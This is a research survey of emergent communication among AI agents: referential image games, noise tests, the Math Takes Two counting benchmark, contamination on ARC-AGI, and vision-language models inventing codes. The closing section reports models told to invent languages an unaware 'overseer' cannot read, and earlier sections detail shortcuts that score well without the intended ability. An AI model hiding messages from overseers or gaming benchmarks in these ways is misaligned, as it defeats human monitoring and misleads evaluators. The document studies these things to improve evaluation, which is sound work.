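*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (Mihai and Hare, 2021) measured how much the choice of visual network matters. The agents played with images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The sender saw only the target, so it could not describe how the target compared with the other images. It wrote up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 100, and the receiver had to find the target among 128 candidates. The visual network was a version of VGG with one of three kinds of weights: weights already trained on labelled photographs, random weights that stayed fixed, or random weights that changed as the agents learned the game.

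To see whether messages carried information about the class, Mihai and Hare looked at how the receiver ranked all 128 candidates. On average, 13.7 of them, including the target, were in the target's class. If the message conveys the class, the other candidates in that class should also rank high. Mihai and Hare measured how many of the receiver's top five candidates belonged to the target's class, and the average rank of all candidates in that class.

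The results can be compared with those of two hypothetical receivers. If a receiver always puts the target first and orders the rest at random, the average rank of images in the target's class is about 60. Mihai and Hare give 1.0 as the corresponding number of class members in the top five, but the other four places will contain an average of 0.4 by chance, so 1.4 is a better baseline. If a receiver puts every member of the class ahead of all other images, the average rank is 7.35 and all of the top five are class members.

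| Visual network | Inputs and task | Games won | Target's class in top five | Average rank of class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled photographs | Identical images | 90% | 1.86 | 46.3 |
| Random, fixed | Identical images | 93% | 1.69 | 51.7 |
| Learned in the game | Identical images | 94% | 1.50 | 57.1 |
| Learned in the game | Sender's image noisy and rotated | 90% | 1.58 | 55.8 |
| Learned in the game | Same, and sender must also predict the rotation | 72% | 2.05 | 42.9 |
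| Learned in the game | Each agent gets its own altered copy | 72% | 2.00 | 42.4 |
| Learned in the game | Same, and sender must also predict the rotation | 53% | 2.22 | 37.2 |

The agents that learned their visual features by playing the game won most often, but their messages were the least related to the image's class. Their scores of 1.50 and 57.1 are close to those of a code that identifies individual images regardless of what they show. The random network did slightly better on both measures, which is consistent with earlier findings that untrained networks of this type provide usable image features. Pretraining on labelled photographs helped most. Some of the meaning that researchers have found in agents' codes therefore probably came from the human labels used in pretraining.

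Changing the task had at least as large an effect. When the sender also had to predict how far its image had been rotated, which is easier for a network that recognises the object, the receiver's ranking reflected the object's class much more strongly. The same happened when the two agents saw separately cropped and recoloured copies of the target. Adding noise to the sender's image without rotating it made almost no difference, presumably because a code based on fine detail can tolerate a little noise. In the rows for networks trained in the game, lower scores go with more information about the class.

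Even the best result in the table is far from 5 and 7.35. The measure also depends on the receiver's visual network, because the receiver ranks candidates by comparing the message with its representation of each image. If the network gives all cars similar representations, cars will rank high whenever the target is a car, even if the message is an arbitrary label for one picture. This favours the network trained on labelled photographs.

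Agents whose messages conveyed only the class would win 7 per cent of games, so the messages in all these experiments carried other information too. Mihai and Hare acknowledge that they cannot tell whether that information was a meaningful attribute, such as the colour of a car, or a robust hash of the pixels.

### Noise tests with later networks

Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, repeated the noise test with images of random pixels. They trained their agents, including the visual networks, from scratch on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The sender saw the target and sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver chose among 128 candidates, so chance accuracy was 0.8 per cent. In some runs the agents trained on identical images, and in others each agent got its own altered copy. The agents either shared one visual network or had one each.

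The last column below gives the mutual information between symbols and the 1,000 object categories, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Training images | Visual networks | New photographs | Pixel noise | Information about categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 84.7% | not above chance |
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Altered copies | Shared | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |
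| Altered copies | Separate | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |

The agents that scored best on photographs could again also communicate about noise. A hash that spread images evenly across 2,048 messages would win 97.0 per cent of these games, and the agents with a shared network came within about four percentage points of that on photographs.

The agents in the second row won 43.4 per cent of the noise games, more than fifty times the chance rate, yet their symbols were weakly related to object categories on real photographs. Success on noise therefore does not prove that agents' symbols are unrelated to object categories. With so many symbols and only about 50,000 test pictures, symbols assigned at random would also score around 0.5, so a permutation test (which compares the real score with scores for shuffled symbols) was needed to show that the agents did better than chance.

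Dessì and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the visual features that each sender had learned. It named the object correctly in about 60 per cent of photographs when the sender had been trained on altered copies, but in less than 5 per cent when the sender had been trained on identical images. In this experiment, success on noise was therefore a good indicator, though not proof, that a code had little conceptual content.

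The problem persists when agents use pretrained vision networks. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, gave agents features from DINOv2, a more recent vision network, and trained them to tell apart photographs from the same category. As in 2018, the agents' embeddings grew more similar to each other and less similar to the input, and the agents communicated about Gaussian noise with above-chance success.

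Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tried to stop the drift. They added a penalty to the training loss:

(1 − sender–receiver score) + (1 − sender–input score) + (1 − receiver–input score)

The three scores come from representational similarity analysis. With the penalty, both agents stayed close to the input and communicated about photographs as well as before, but they still beat chance on noise. Success on noise is therefore not a reliable sign that agents have drifted from their input. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the agents' closer agreement about noise may partly explain the result. Their similarity score on noise was 0.54 with the penalty and 0.43 without it.

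Unlike the noise test, the similarity analysis shows how agents treat real photographs. The useful score compares an agent with the input. A high score between sender and receiver shows only that they agree, and Dessì and colleagues found scores of at least 0.96 even among agents that failed completely on noise. A low score against the input is also hard to interpret by itself, because an agent that kept only the difference between living and non-living things would lose most of the input's similarity structure and still have a concept. The separate check on photographs of the same concept is therefore very important in the 2018 study.

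Agents that fail on noise may still rely partly on low-level image features. *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues, 2023) connected seven existing vision networks through small trainable layers and let them exchange lists of 16 or 64 numbers instead of symbols. The agents picked the right photograph out of 64 in 95 to 99 per cent of games, and every pair performed at chance on noise. The study also decomposed one pair's messages into separate features, one of which grouped black dogs of several breeds on white backgrounds, including a drawing.

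On photographs of scenes, the same feature picked out dark objects against snow or tablecloths, without any dogs, so it may not be the concept it looks like. Mahaut and colleagues suggest that such features may combine simpler properties, such as the colours of foreground and background. Agents that fail on pure noise can therefore still rely partly on colour.

The agents in all these experiments are small by current standards. The 2018 agents are simple networks on top of VGG features, and the repetitions from 2021 to 2024 either train one mid-sized vision network per agent or add thin layers to existing ones. The results show what the payoff of a discrimination game allows, but they are weak evidence about how agents built from the large multimodal models of 2026 would communicate.

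*EmCom-Diffusion* (2026) continues the search for better measures by using image generation to test how far messages reflect the pictures they describe. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) shows that agents can agree on messages that carry little information about the images. In its main method, the listener checks proposed messages against its own perception before adopting them. In a control condition, the listener adopted every proposal, and the two agents' messages had a high similarity score. But the agents used only 3.5 different messages on average, compared with 91 under the main method, and an agent could retrieve only 15.8 per cent of images from its partner's messages, compared with 62.0 per cent.

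## A worked case: the Math Takes Two counting benchmark

*Math Takes Two*, the 2026 benchmark for mathematical reasoning designed by Sam Cooper and Michael Cooper, generates every picture from a string of at most eight symbols. The rules are published, so anyone can work out what an ideal code would contain and calculate what a given shortcut would score. This is harder with photographs, because nobody can list everything that a photograph shows.

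Cooper and Cooper want to find out whether two agents without mathematical knowledge can invent a number system because they need one to communicate. They think people may have developed numbers in a similar way, when early traders had to refer to quantities of goods that were not in front of them. The sender describes a picture of simple shapes in a message of up to eight characters, using only A, B, C, 0, 1, 2, + and `*`. The receiver gets the message and four pictures, so a random guess is right 25 per cent of the time.

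The game has three phases:

1. In the preconditioning phase, the agents communicate freely and build a shared language.
2. In the practice phase, the sender may only send one message per picture, and both agents learn whether the receiver chose correctly. They go once through 100 examples, which get harder and introduce new shapes and larger numbers.
3. In the test phase, the agents get 100 new examples and no feedback. More new shapes appear, and the numbers grow again.

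The rules forbid pretraining, and they forbid building mathematics into the agents by hand.

### The Bag-Select game

The new shapes and larger numbers are the main change from an earlier counting game, Bag-Select. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2019), the sender saw a bag with up to five objects of type A and up to five of type B, and the receiver had to find that bag among 15. Messages had at most two characters from an alphabet of ten, so a compositional code could use one character for the number of As and the other for the number of Bs.

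Guo and colleagues trained pairs of agents long enough to reach 100 per cent success, but the pairs still did not settle on compositional codes. They did not need to, because there are only 36 different bags and the agents can learn a separate label for each.

Compositional codes did appear when the researchers added iterated learning, in which each new sender first learns to reproduce the previous sender's messages and then plays the game with a new receiver. This worked when the input had a separate slot for each number, worked less well when the input was a picture, and failed when the sender received the objects as an unordered collection. Guo and colleagues report one run per condition, though they say earlier exploratory runs varied little.

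Testing agents on larger numbers than they saw in training can expose a code made of separate labels. Bag-Select cannot do this because its agents see every bag in training. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026) trained agents to communicate about pictures of one to five dots. The receiver had to pick the picture with the same number of dots as the sender's. The agents succeeded 94 to 96 per cent of the time, even when they saw different pictures of the same number. But each number had its own message, with no reusable parts, and for larger numbers the agents typically sent the message for five.

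So the out-of-distribution items in *Math Takes Two* do rule out one kind of empty success, the kind that rests on memorised labels.

### The language behind the pictures

Each picture depicts a string in a small language that uses the same eight symbols as the messages. Three of the 12 shapes have one-letter names (A, B and C), and the other nine have two-letter names (AA, AB and so on). Numbers are written in base 3, so "12" means 1 × 3 + 2 = 5.

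A number directly after a shape gives a vertical column, and a number after `*` gives a horizontal row. Numbers on both sides of `*` give a grid. The `+` sign starts a new region with another shape.

| String | Picture |
|---|---|
| `C` | a single C |
| `B*12` | a row of five Bs |
| `B12*12` | a grid of Bs, five rows by five columns |
| `BB11+AB2` | a column of four BBs and, in a separate region, a column of two ABs |

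In the last string, `BB` names the shape. `11` is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and since no `*` follows, the four copies form a column. The `+` opens a new region, where `AB` names the shape and `2` gives a column of two. The string has eight characters, the maximum length of a message.

The string behind a picture always fits into a message, because the generator produces strings of at most eight tokens. It chooses each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the tokens before it. Cooper and Cooper also set both the number of shapes and the largest number of objects above eight, so there are too few characters to give every shape or every quantity its own, and the players eventually have to combine characters.

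The channel's eight-character messages can carry 24 bits (8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible messages), far more than the two bits needed to choose among four pictures. With numbers of at most two digits (up to 22, which is 8 in decimal), the language can draw 12 × 8 × 8 = 768 different pictures that contain only one kind of shape. Four characters are enough to give each picture its own arbitrary label.

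### Scores of people and networks

Ten pairs of people played a shortened version of the game. At least one person in each pair had a technical background. The pairs spent 30 to 90 minutes developing a code and then about ten minutes on ten practice items and ten test items. The networks answered 100 items in each phase.

| Players | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs (average) | 0.91 | 0.87 |
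| Best baseline network | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Guessing | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The networks fell furthest behind on out-of-distribution items, especially those with new shapes. They did better on new quantities and new arrangements of regions.

The human figures are based on few answers. If all ten pairs answered all their items, the fall from 0.91 to 0.87 is four answers in a hundred, which could easily be chance. The 15-point gap at test between people and the best network is about 2.7 standard errors if the answers are independent, so it is probably real. It is weaker evidence about any single pair, because one item changes a pair's score by ten points.

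People also had knowledge that the networks aren't allowed under the rules. They could already count and multiply, and they had learned positional notation at school. The alphabet gave them hints too, because 0, 1 and 2 beside + and `*` suggest numbers and operations. To a network trained from scratch, the eight characters are interchangeable. The human score shows that people who know arithmetic can solve the task in about an hour, but it isn't evidence about how a number system could arise among players who know no arithmetic.

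### Three kinds of human code

Cooper and Cooper watched how the human pairs built their codes, so they have evidence about the pairs' messages as well as their scores.

Most pairs gave each character position a fixed meaning. They typically used one character each for the shape, the number of rows and the number of columns of the first group, and three more for the second group. A receiver can decode such a message quickly. When there were more shapes or larger numbers than one character could distinguish, the pairs had to leave something out.

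Some pairs used the characters to answer questions about the picture, such as which shape was the most common or how many objects were in the longest line. Two or three answers usually identified the picture. If the shape was new, the number was often still familiar, so the receiver could rely on the number alone.

The two remaining strategies came from pairs who tried to work out how the pictures were made. One pair wrote shapes and numbers in base 6, using the six letters and digits, with + between groups and `*` between shape, rows and columns. The other pair rediscovered the designers' base-3 system. They named the shape and then gave the total number of objects in base 3, so two rows of six and six rows of two got the same message. They got one item wrong because of this in practice. At test they got every out-of-distribution item right and one familiar item wrong.

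These codes differ greatly in how well they would cope with larger numbers, but the scores hardly reflect this. Cooper and Cooper report a standard deviation between pairs of only 0.56 items at test (and 0.81 in practice), which they take as a sign that the results are reproducible. Neither value can come exactly from ten whole-number scores with the reported means of 8.7 and 9.1, so some pairs may have answered a different number of items or received partial credit. Even so, pairs with quite different codes evidently scored much alike. Ten items with four candidates each are too few, and the candidates too easy to narrow down, to distinguish a code that happens to work for those items from one that would extend indefinitely.

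### Baselines that send a rough picture

The networks approach the task differently from the human pairs. One part turns the sender's picture into eight characters, and a second part tries to redraw the picture from them. A similarity network compares the redrawn picture with the four candidates and picks the closest. In one training regime, the redrawing network learned first and stayed fixed while the similarity network learned to match. In the other, both learned together to choose the right candidate.

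A correct choice in this set-up shows that the redrawn picture was closer to the target than to three other pictures. A blurred image with roughly the right amount of black in roughly the right places might be enough, so the score does not show whether any character stands for a shape or a number.

The architecture of the simplest baseline makes that unlikely. It applies small filters to the picture, averages their responses over the full height of each of eight vertical strips, and produces one character per strip. Each character can therefore depend only on the average texture of its strip. Parts of the message do stand for parts of the picture, but those parts are strips, so no character stands for "five" when a grid has five columns. The more elaborate baselines use deeper networks without this restriction, so their characters could in principle stand for anything.

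A code for rough pictures would also fit the results. It would work on somewhat larger grids, which only put black in more places, and do badly on shapes whose details it had not been trained to reproduce. This is a guess from the architecture and the scores, and confirming it would require examining the messages.

Ben Zion and colleagues proved that, in games of this kind, a reconstruction loss based on squared pixel error pushes similar pictures towards the same message. But pictures with similar pixels may not contain similar numbers of objects. Four rows of five and five rows of four contain the same number of objects, yet they may overlap less than two grids with different counts.

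### An arbitrary code of one or two characters

Cooper and Cooper acknowledge that agents might succeed by matching low-level image features or by knowing the test distribution in advance. The two bans make this harder, as do the new shapes and larger numbers in each phase. The calculations below, which are not Cooper and Cooper's, show how much protection these measures give by applying the formula for arbitrary codes, and some simple counting, to the published rules.

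If both agents use the same hash function to map the pixels to one of the eight characters, their expected accuracy with four candidates is (8/4) × (1 − (7/8)⁴) = 0.828. The remaining errors quickly disappear as messages get longer.

| Characters sent | Possible messages | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 82.8% |
| 2 | 64 | 97.7% |
| 3 | 512 | 99.7% |
| 8 | 16,777,216 | one failure in about 11 million rounds |

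One meaningless character would match the best baseline during practice and beat it by about 11 points at test. Two characters would beat the human pairs. New shapes and larger numbers would make no difference, because hashing requires no memorisation.

As in the photograph games, the hash works only if both agents see exactly the same image of the target. The generating language has no symbol for position, size or noise, which suggests that the same string always gives the same picture. The only way to find out whether the two agents receive identical copies is to check the public code, which readers should do before interpreting a high score on this benchmark.

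The rules may forbid writing a checksum into both agents, since that is arguably hard-coding mathematics. But the agents could get much the same effect from a shared vision network with random weights and eight outputs. The sender would send the character whose output is highest, and the receiver would run the same network on each candidate to find a match. This requires no pretraining and no built-in arithmetic beyond what every neural network does. The network would spread pictures across the characters less evenly than a good hash. Even so, if half of all pictures got the same character and the other half were divided evenly among the remaining seven, the pair would win 68 per cent of rounds with one character. A second network could supply another character.

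The formula also holds for groupings that are not arbitrary. If the sender sorts pictures into eight equally common levels of darkness and sends the level, the pair again wins 82.8 per cent of rounds. This code still works when the picture shifts slightly. If the program draws every object at the same size, a picture with more objects contains more black, so the code would also look like a primitive number system. An analyst who plotted messages against the number of objects would find a clear trend, although the agents had measured only how dark each picture was.

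Other number games control for this. Mihai and colleagues kept the black area between 5 and 10 per cent of the picture for every number of dots. Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Communication for Numerical Concepts Generalization*, shrank the objects as their number grew, so that the total area stayed about the same. Adding the same control to *Math Takes Two* would make the darkness code much weaker and would take almost no work.

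### A message that means "something new"

Agents could use a simpler shortcut on the items with new shapes. The sender could reserve one character for any shape it has never seen, and the receiver could respond to that character by choosing the candidate that looks unfamiliar. If the target is the only novel picture among the four, the pair always wins without having to describe the shape or count anything.

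The trick works less well when more of the wrong candidates are also novel. If each of the three wrong candidates is independently novel with probability q, and the receiver guesses among the novel candidates, its expected accuracy is (1 − (1 − q)⁴) / (4q).

| Chance that a wrong candidate is novel | Expected accuracy on novel targets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 47% |
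| 100% | 25% |

How much this matters depends on how the program chooses the wrong candidates for out-of-distribution items. If it draws them from familiar pictures, the agents could score perfectly on new shapes just by recognising what they have already seen. Reporting the number of novel candidates per item would make results easier to interpret.

Mihai and colleagues' agents developed a similar message without anyone designing it. They reused their message for five on larger numbers, so it in effect meant "five or more". That message would correctly identify a picture of six dots whenever no picture of five was among the candidates, and the round would count as successful extrapolation.

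Using such a message is not always cheating. The human pairs who answered questions about a picture also managed with partial descriptions when the shape was new, and a person who hears an unknown word and sees one unknown object will reasonably connect the two. But the benchmark is meant to test whether the agents have a number system that extends to new quantities, and the message "something new" does not distinguish nine objects from ninety.

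### Writing out the generator's own string

With the published generator, a fully compositional code can achieve a perfect score. A programmer can give the sender a parser that finds the regions of a picture, recognises the shape in each, counts rows and columns, and writes the result in the designers' language. For a five-by-five grid of Bs, the sender sends `B12*12`. The receiver parses its four candidates in the same way and chooses the one whose string matches the message. Some pictures have more than one string (`B` and `B1` both produce a single B), so the parser needs a fixed convention for choosing one.

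As long as the parser knows all 12 shapes, this pair makes no mistakes in any phase. Its messages also have the properties researchers hope to find in an emergent language. Each character has a stable role, the numerals extend to quantities the pair has never seen, and the message changes in the right place when a column is added. Measures of compositionality would correctly give these messages high scores.

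But the agents did not develop this code themselves. They use base 3 because Cooper and Cooper do, and the distinction between shapes and numbers came from the people who wrote the generator. The pair shows that agents can communicate with a compositional code, but it is no evidence that the need to communicate leads agents to develop one.

A reader cannot tell the difference from the messages alone. The human pair that rediscovered base 3 studied examples for about an hour and then wrote numerals like the parser's. They already knew what a number base was, so they too were applying something they had learned elsewhere. Finding out where a code came from requires a record of the agents' design and training.

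Between a hand-written parser and agents that start from nothing, there are many degrees of help:

- A developer can reserve positions in the message for shape, rows and columns, as most of the human pairs did, and leave the agents to fill them.
- A developer can feed the sender a list in which the attributes already have separate places. Bag-Select produced its clearest compositional code with that kind of input.
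- A researcher can tune the training. Guo and colleagues fixed the length of the learning phase so that a compositional language of their own making could be fully learned in it.
- A researcher can teach the agents about quantity before they communicate. Zhou and colleagues first trained their sender to recognise 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 16 and 32 objects, and then had the agents practise simple arithmetic with their messages.

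The last of these was deliberate. Zhou and colleagues object that numbers in Guo's game are merely labels for classes, and argue that agents which communicate single quantities have no reason to learn how the quantities are related. With their two-stage training, agents could generalise to unseen quantities after a few examples of them, and the messages reflected the order of the numbers. This is a useful result about what such training can achieve, but it would not count under the rules of *Math Takes Two*, because the number sense came from pretraining.

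### Which shortcuts the bans exclude

The two bans cover different routes to the same score, and some routes escape both.

| Way of scoring well | Ban on pretraining | Ban on hard-coded mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum of the pixels, written by hand | does not apply | probably excludes it |
| Shared random network used as a hash | does not apply | does not apply |
| Eight levels of darkness, learned in the game | does not apply | does not apply |
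| A character for "something new" | does not apply | does not apply |
| Hand-written parser for the generator's language | does not apply | excludes it |
| Parser learned from generated pictures and their strings | excludes it | does not apply |

Changing the game would block the shortcuts in the second, third and fourth rows more effectively than adding another rule. Showing the two agents different renderings of the target would defeat the random network, keeping total area constant would defeat the darkness scale, and including several novel candidates per item would defeat the message for novelty. A parser would still work after all three changes because they leave intact the content it reads, and the benchmark's only defense against parsers is to ban them.

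A score gives little help in enforcing the rules. Agents that had invented a good number system would get close to 1, so a perfect result does not show that a pair broke the rules, even though humans score 0.87. A pair that breaks the rules can also have an unremarkable score, as the one-character hash does with 82.8 per cent. Separate scores for familiar and new items are slightly more informative, because a hash does equally well on both, while a code learned from limited experience would probably do somewhat worse on new shapes. But a parser that knows every shape also does equally well on both, as would an ideal invented code.

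Judges would have to see how the agents were built and trained, and they would need a clear definition of pretraining, which the benchmark's own materials leave in some doubt. Cooper and Cooper designed the generator so that researchers could build training curricula with it, and they suggest that agents with flexible assumptions about possible test conditions may generalise better. One of their baselines went through what they call pre-training, in which it learned to reproduce pictures using 50,000 examples before it had to send any symbols. The ban presumably allows this, because learning to reproduce pictures is very different from learning arithmetic. But a developer who used the generator to show agents all 12 shapes in the same way could claim to have followed that precedent, and the agents would then have seen the supposedly new shapes before the test.

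## Knowledge of the test distribution acquired before the test

The ban on pretraining in *Math Takes Two* is hard to apply because agents can start a test with several kinds of relevant knowledge. They may have trained on the test items, or on thousands of other items of the same kind. A designer may have built in knowledge of how the test items are generated. Agents may also have general knowledge, such as a human language, that happens to suit the task.

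All of this can raise a score, but a private test set, whose items the benchmark's owners never publish, keeps out only the first.

| What the agents have before the test | Example | Does a private test set block it? |
|---|---|---|
| The test items | A model trained on web pages that contain the questions and answers | Yes, while the items stay private |
| Many items of the same kind | A model that has practised on 10,000 similar problems | No |
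| A designer's knowledge of the generator or its regularities | A parser that turns each *Math Takes Two* picture back into its string | No |
| General knowledge from pretraining | A language model that already knows English when it plays a communication game | No |

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes test-data contamination, in which the training data contain test items or near-copies of them, from task contamination, in which the training data contain other examples of the same task. The paper illustrates task contamination with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model that has seen three such problems may have to reason its way through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may answer the next one by completing a familiar pattern.

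Developers can search their training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar content. Matching text alone would have missed paraphrased test items, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. But a newly written problem of the same kind as a test item could pass all three checks because it is not a copy.

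### Grid puzzles and the 2020 contest

The best-documented case comes from outside communication games. François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems that its developers did not prepare it for. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format, which ARC-AGI-2 kept in 2025.

Each task shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. Grids are at most 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten values, which people see as colours. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes one task in which the rule is to draw cyan diamonds symmetrically around red line segments. The solver has two attempts to get every cell right.

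Every task follows its own logic, so in principle nobody can prepare for it. The designers assume only what they call Core Knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple topology and elementary arithmetic, which children typically have before age four. Official scores come from tasks that developers of the competing systems have never seen.

In 2020, 913 teams entered the first formal contest. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by brute-force search over a library of hand-written primitives. A primitive is a small operation on a grid, such as rotating it, swapping two colours or keeping only the largest object. A search of this kind works as follows:

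1. Chain the primitives together in every possible order, up to some length.
2. Run each chain on the first grid of every demonstration pair.
3. Keep the chains that produce the correct second grid every time.
4. Apply a surviving chain to the test grid.

With 100 primitives, there are only 10,000 two-step chains, which a computer can try very quickly. There are a million three-step chains. Vahdati and colleagues report that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps, and that some types of transformation recur. A programmer who has studied the public tasks can therefore write a library that also covers some of the private ones.

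The winning program had not memorised any private task, but it built the rule for each task it solved from primitives, operations that the programmer had already supplied. How far this counts against the program depends on what the primitives encode. An operation that finds the largest object encodes an idea that the benchmark explicitly allows, whereas one that someone added because the same transformation recurred in the public tasks encodes the puzzle writers' habits.

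### Covering the task space with practice tasks

Language models can get similar help without a hand-written library. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contests, describes a simple training loop:

1. A model generates new tasks in the style of the benchmark.
2. It tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the solutions.
4. The model trains on the reasoning it produced.
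5. The cycle starts again with the improved model.

The check lets the loop run without people marking the answers. ARC-AGI suits this well because its answers are easy to verify. The foundation estimates that the loop can scale to millions of tasks. If these tasks cover the range of possible puzzles densely enough, a private task will usually resemble one the model has already practised, and the model will have little or nothing to work out during the test.

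The more closely the distribution of the private tasks matches that of the public ones, the more it helps to practice on imitations of the public tasks. Benchmark designers usually want the two sets to match anyway, so that the public tasks are fair preparation.

The 2025 contest shows that a private test set does not stop teams from using synthetic practice tasks. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24 per cent on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 with a fairly small model of four billion parameters. Chollet and colleagues say the team relied heavily on synthetic data, and Vahdati and colleagues say it needed hundreds of thousands of examples. During the test, NVARC also trained its model further on each task's demonstrations, so the score does not isolate the effect of the synthetic tasks.

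CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, gives some idea of how well a system can do without practice tasks. It starts with random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It solved at least 20 per cent of the tasks on ARC-AGI-1 but only 4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. These scores still reflect some prior knowledge, because the designers built certain symmetries into the network.

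A private test set can also leak through its scores. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated querying of the same hidden test set as a form of contamination, since a team can keep whatever changes raise its score without ever seeing an item. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, about ten each. The organisers used one set of 120 tasks for the running leaderboard and another for the final scores, which limits what a team can gain from repeated submissions. The leaderboard set is only semi-private because the organisers also use it to test commercial models over the internet, which sends the tasks to the companies' servers.

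### The colour code in Gemini 3's reasoning

Vahdati and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and more than 96 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 by February 2026. Based on a passage in Gemini's reasoning, the ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models have overfitted to both benchmarks, meaning they are too closely adapted to this type of puzzle for their scores to show general ability.

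Models receive the grids as lists of digits. The foundation's prompt doesn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet Gemini wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC-AGI uses these colours for 3 and 6. Someone who knew the ten colours but had to guess their digits would get both right once in 90 tries, so coincidence is unlikely. Gemini had evidently recognised the puzzles from the layout of the digits and knew their colour code from training.

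That is good evidence that the model was familiar with the format, but it doesn't show that the model had seen this particular task or remembered its answer. It also doesn't show that Google ran a training loop like the one above, because a model could have learned the colour code from public tasks, papers and program code on the web. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional, or how much it raises scores.

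Some familiarity with the format may even be needed for a fair test. The blog post *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024) points out that people see coloured pictures while a model gets a block of text, and argues that most people probably could not solve the text version. They would first have to recognise the data format, notice that the numbers form grids and print the grids neatly. A model that knows the format can skip these steps, as people do when they see the picture. On this view, knowing the colour code partly makes up for getting text instead of pictures.

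Vahdati and colleagues cannot separate better reasoning from contamination in the scores of larger models either. They suggest looking at how well systems transfer from one version of the benchmark to the next, and find that scores fall by a factor of two to three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 across very different methods. But the second version is also harder for people. An average person solved 77 per cent of the public evaluation tasks in one study of ARC-AGI-1 and 60 per cent in tests of ARC-AGI-2, and the time per task rose from about 30 seconds to 300. Some of the fall in machine scores must therefore come from difficulty, and the comparison does not show how much comes from lost familiarity.

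Knowing that a model is familiar with the test distribution also doesn't establish which rule it used to get an answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) investigate this separate problem in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*

### Players that already know a language

In most of the communication games discussed so far, the agents started with no words. Many recent studies instead use pretrained language models, which are already fluent in at least one compositional language. Their training data also covers codes, abbreviations, number systems and invented languages. If these models produce a structured code, the structure may come from their training.

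In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had four vision-language models (GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Llama 4 Maverick) play a discrimination game. Sender and receiver saw the same ten pictures in different orders, so chance was 10 per cent. The pictures were photographs, computer-generated scenes of simple objects, or flags. Each score is an average over 300 rounds. The models did not train during the game and followed one of three instructions: describe the target in ordinary language, invent a concise language, or invent a language that an outsider could not understand.

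In ordinary language, GPT-4o identified 78 per cent of flags with one-word messages and 97 per cent when it could use up to 100 words. When limited to one word, it often made up words, such as "Laptopcat" and "Surfdog" for photographs, but it almost stopped doing so when allowed two. When told to invent a concise language, it did somewhat better with messages of the same length, identifying 89 per cent of flags with about ten characters, compared with 79 per cent in ordinary language.

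The concise languages were not very compositional. Their vocabularies averaged between 8.6 and 13.1 entries for ten pictures, depending on the model. That is close to one label per picture, although many labels were English compounds such as "Snowswoop". The secret languages had more reusable parts. Maverick described a person hitting a baseball outdoors as "Hum-Neb-Act-Hit-Out-Vel-Kri", where "Hum" stands for human, "Act-Hit" for hitting and "Out" for outdoors.

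Carmeli and colleagues tested the secret languages with three kinds of receiver. One got the sender's vocabulary, one made up its own language from the same pictures, and one (the "overseer") did not know there was a secret language. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the sender.

| Pictures | Receiver | Has sender's vocabulary | Makes up its own | Unaware of the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
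| Photographs | GPT-4o | 97% | 60% | 48% |
| Photographs | Qwen | 85% | 15% | 13% |
| Photographs | Pixtral | 84% | 15% | 11% |
| Flags | GPT-4o | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| Flags | Qwen | 94% | 43% | 27% |
| Flags | Pixtral | 88% | 22% | 12% |

Qwen could use GPT-4o's language on photographs when it had the vocabulary, but did little better than chance without it. A second copy of GPT-4o still won 60 per cent of rounds without the vocabulary. Greater skill does not fully explain this gap, because when Qwen was the sender and the receiver lacked the vocabulary, a second copy of Qwen did better than GPT-4o on all three kinds of picture (42 against 17 per cent on photographs).

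Two copies of a model tend to make the same arbitrary choices, so they can share much of a code before they exchange any messages. In Lewis's terms, they have less of a convention left to establish. The shared hash function is a similar case, since both agents also start with the same rule.

English also helps outsiders interpret the messages. Fifteen people who had not seen the vocabularies tried to match GPT-4o's messages to flags. They got 43 per cent right with the concise language and 31 per cent with the one meant to be secret. Even the lower score was three times the chance rate, so the messages must have contained something that people recognise.

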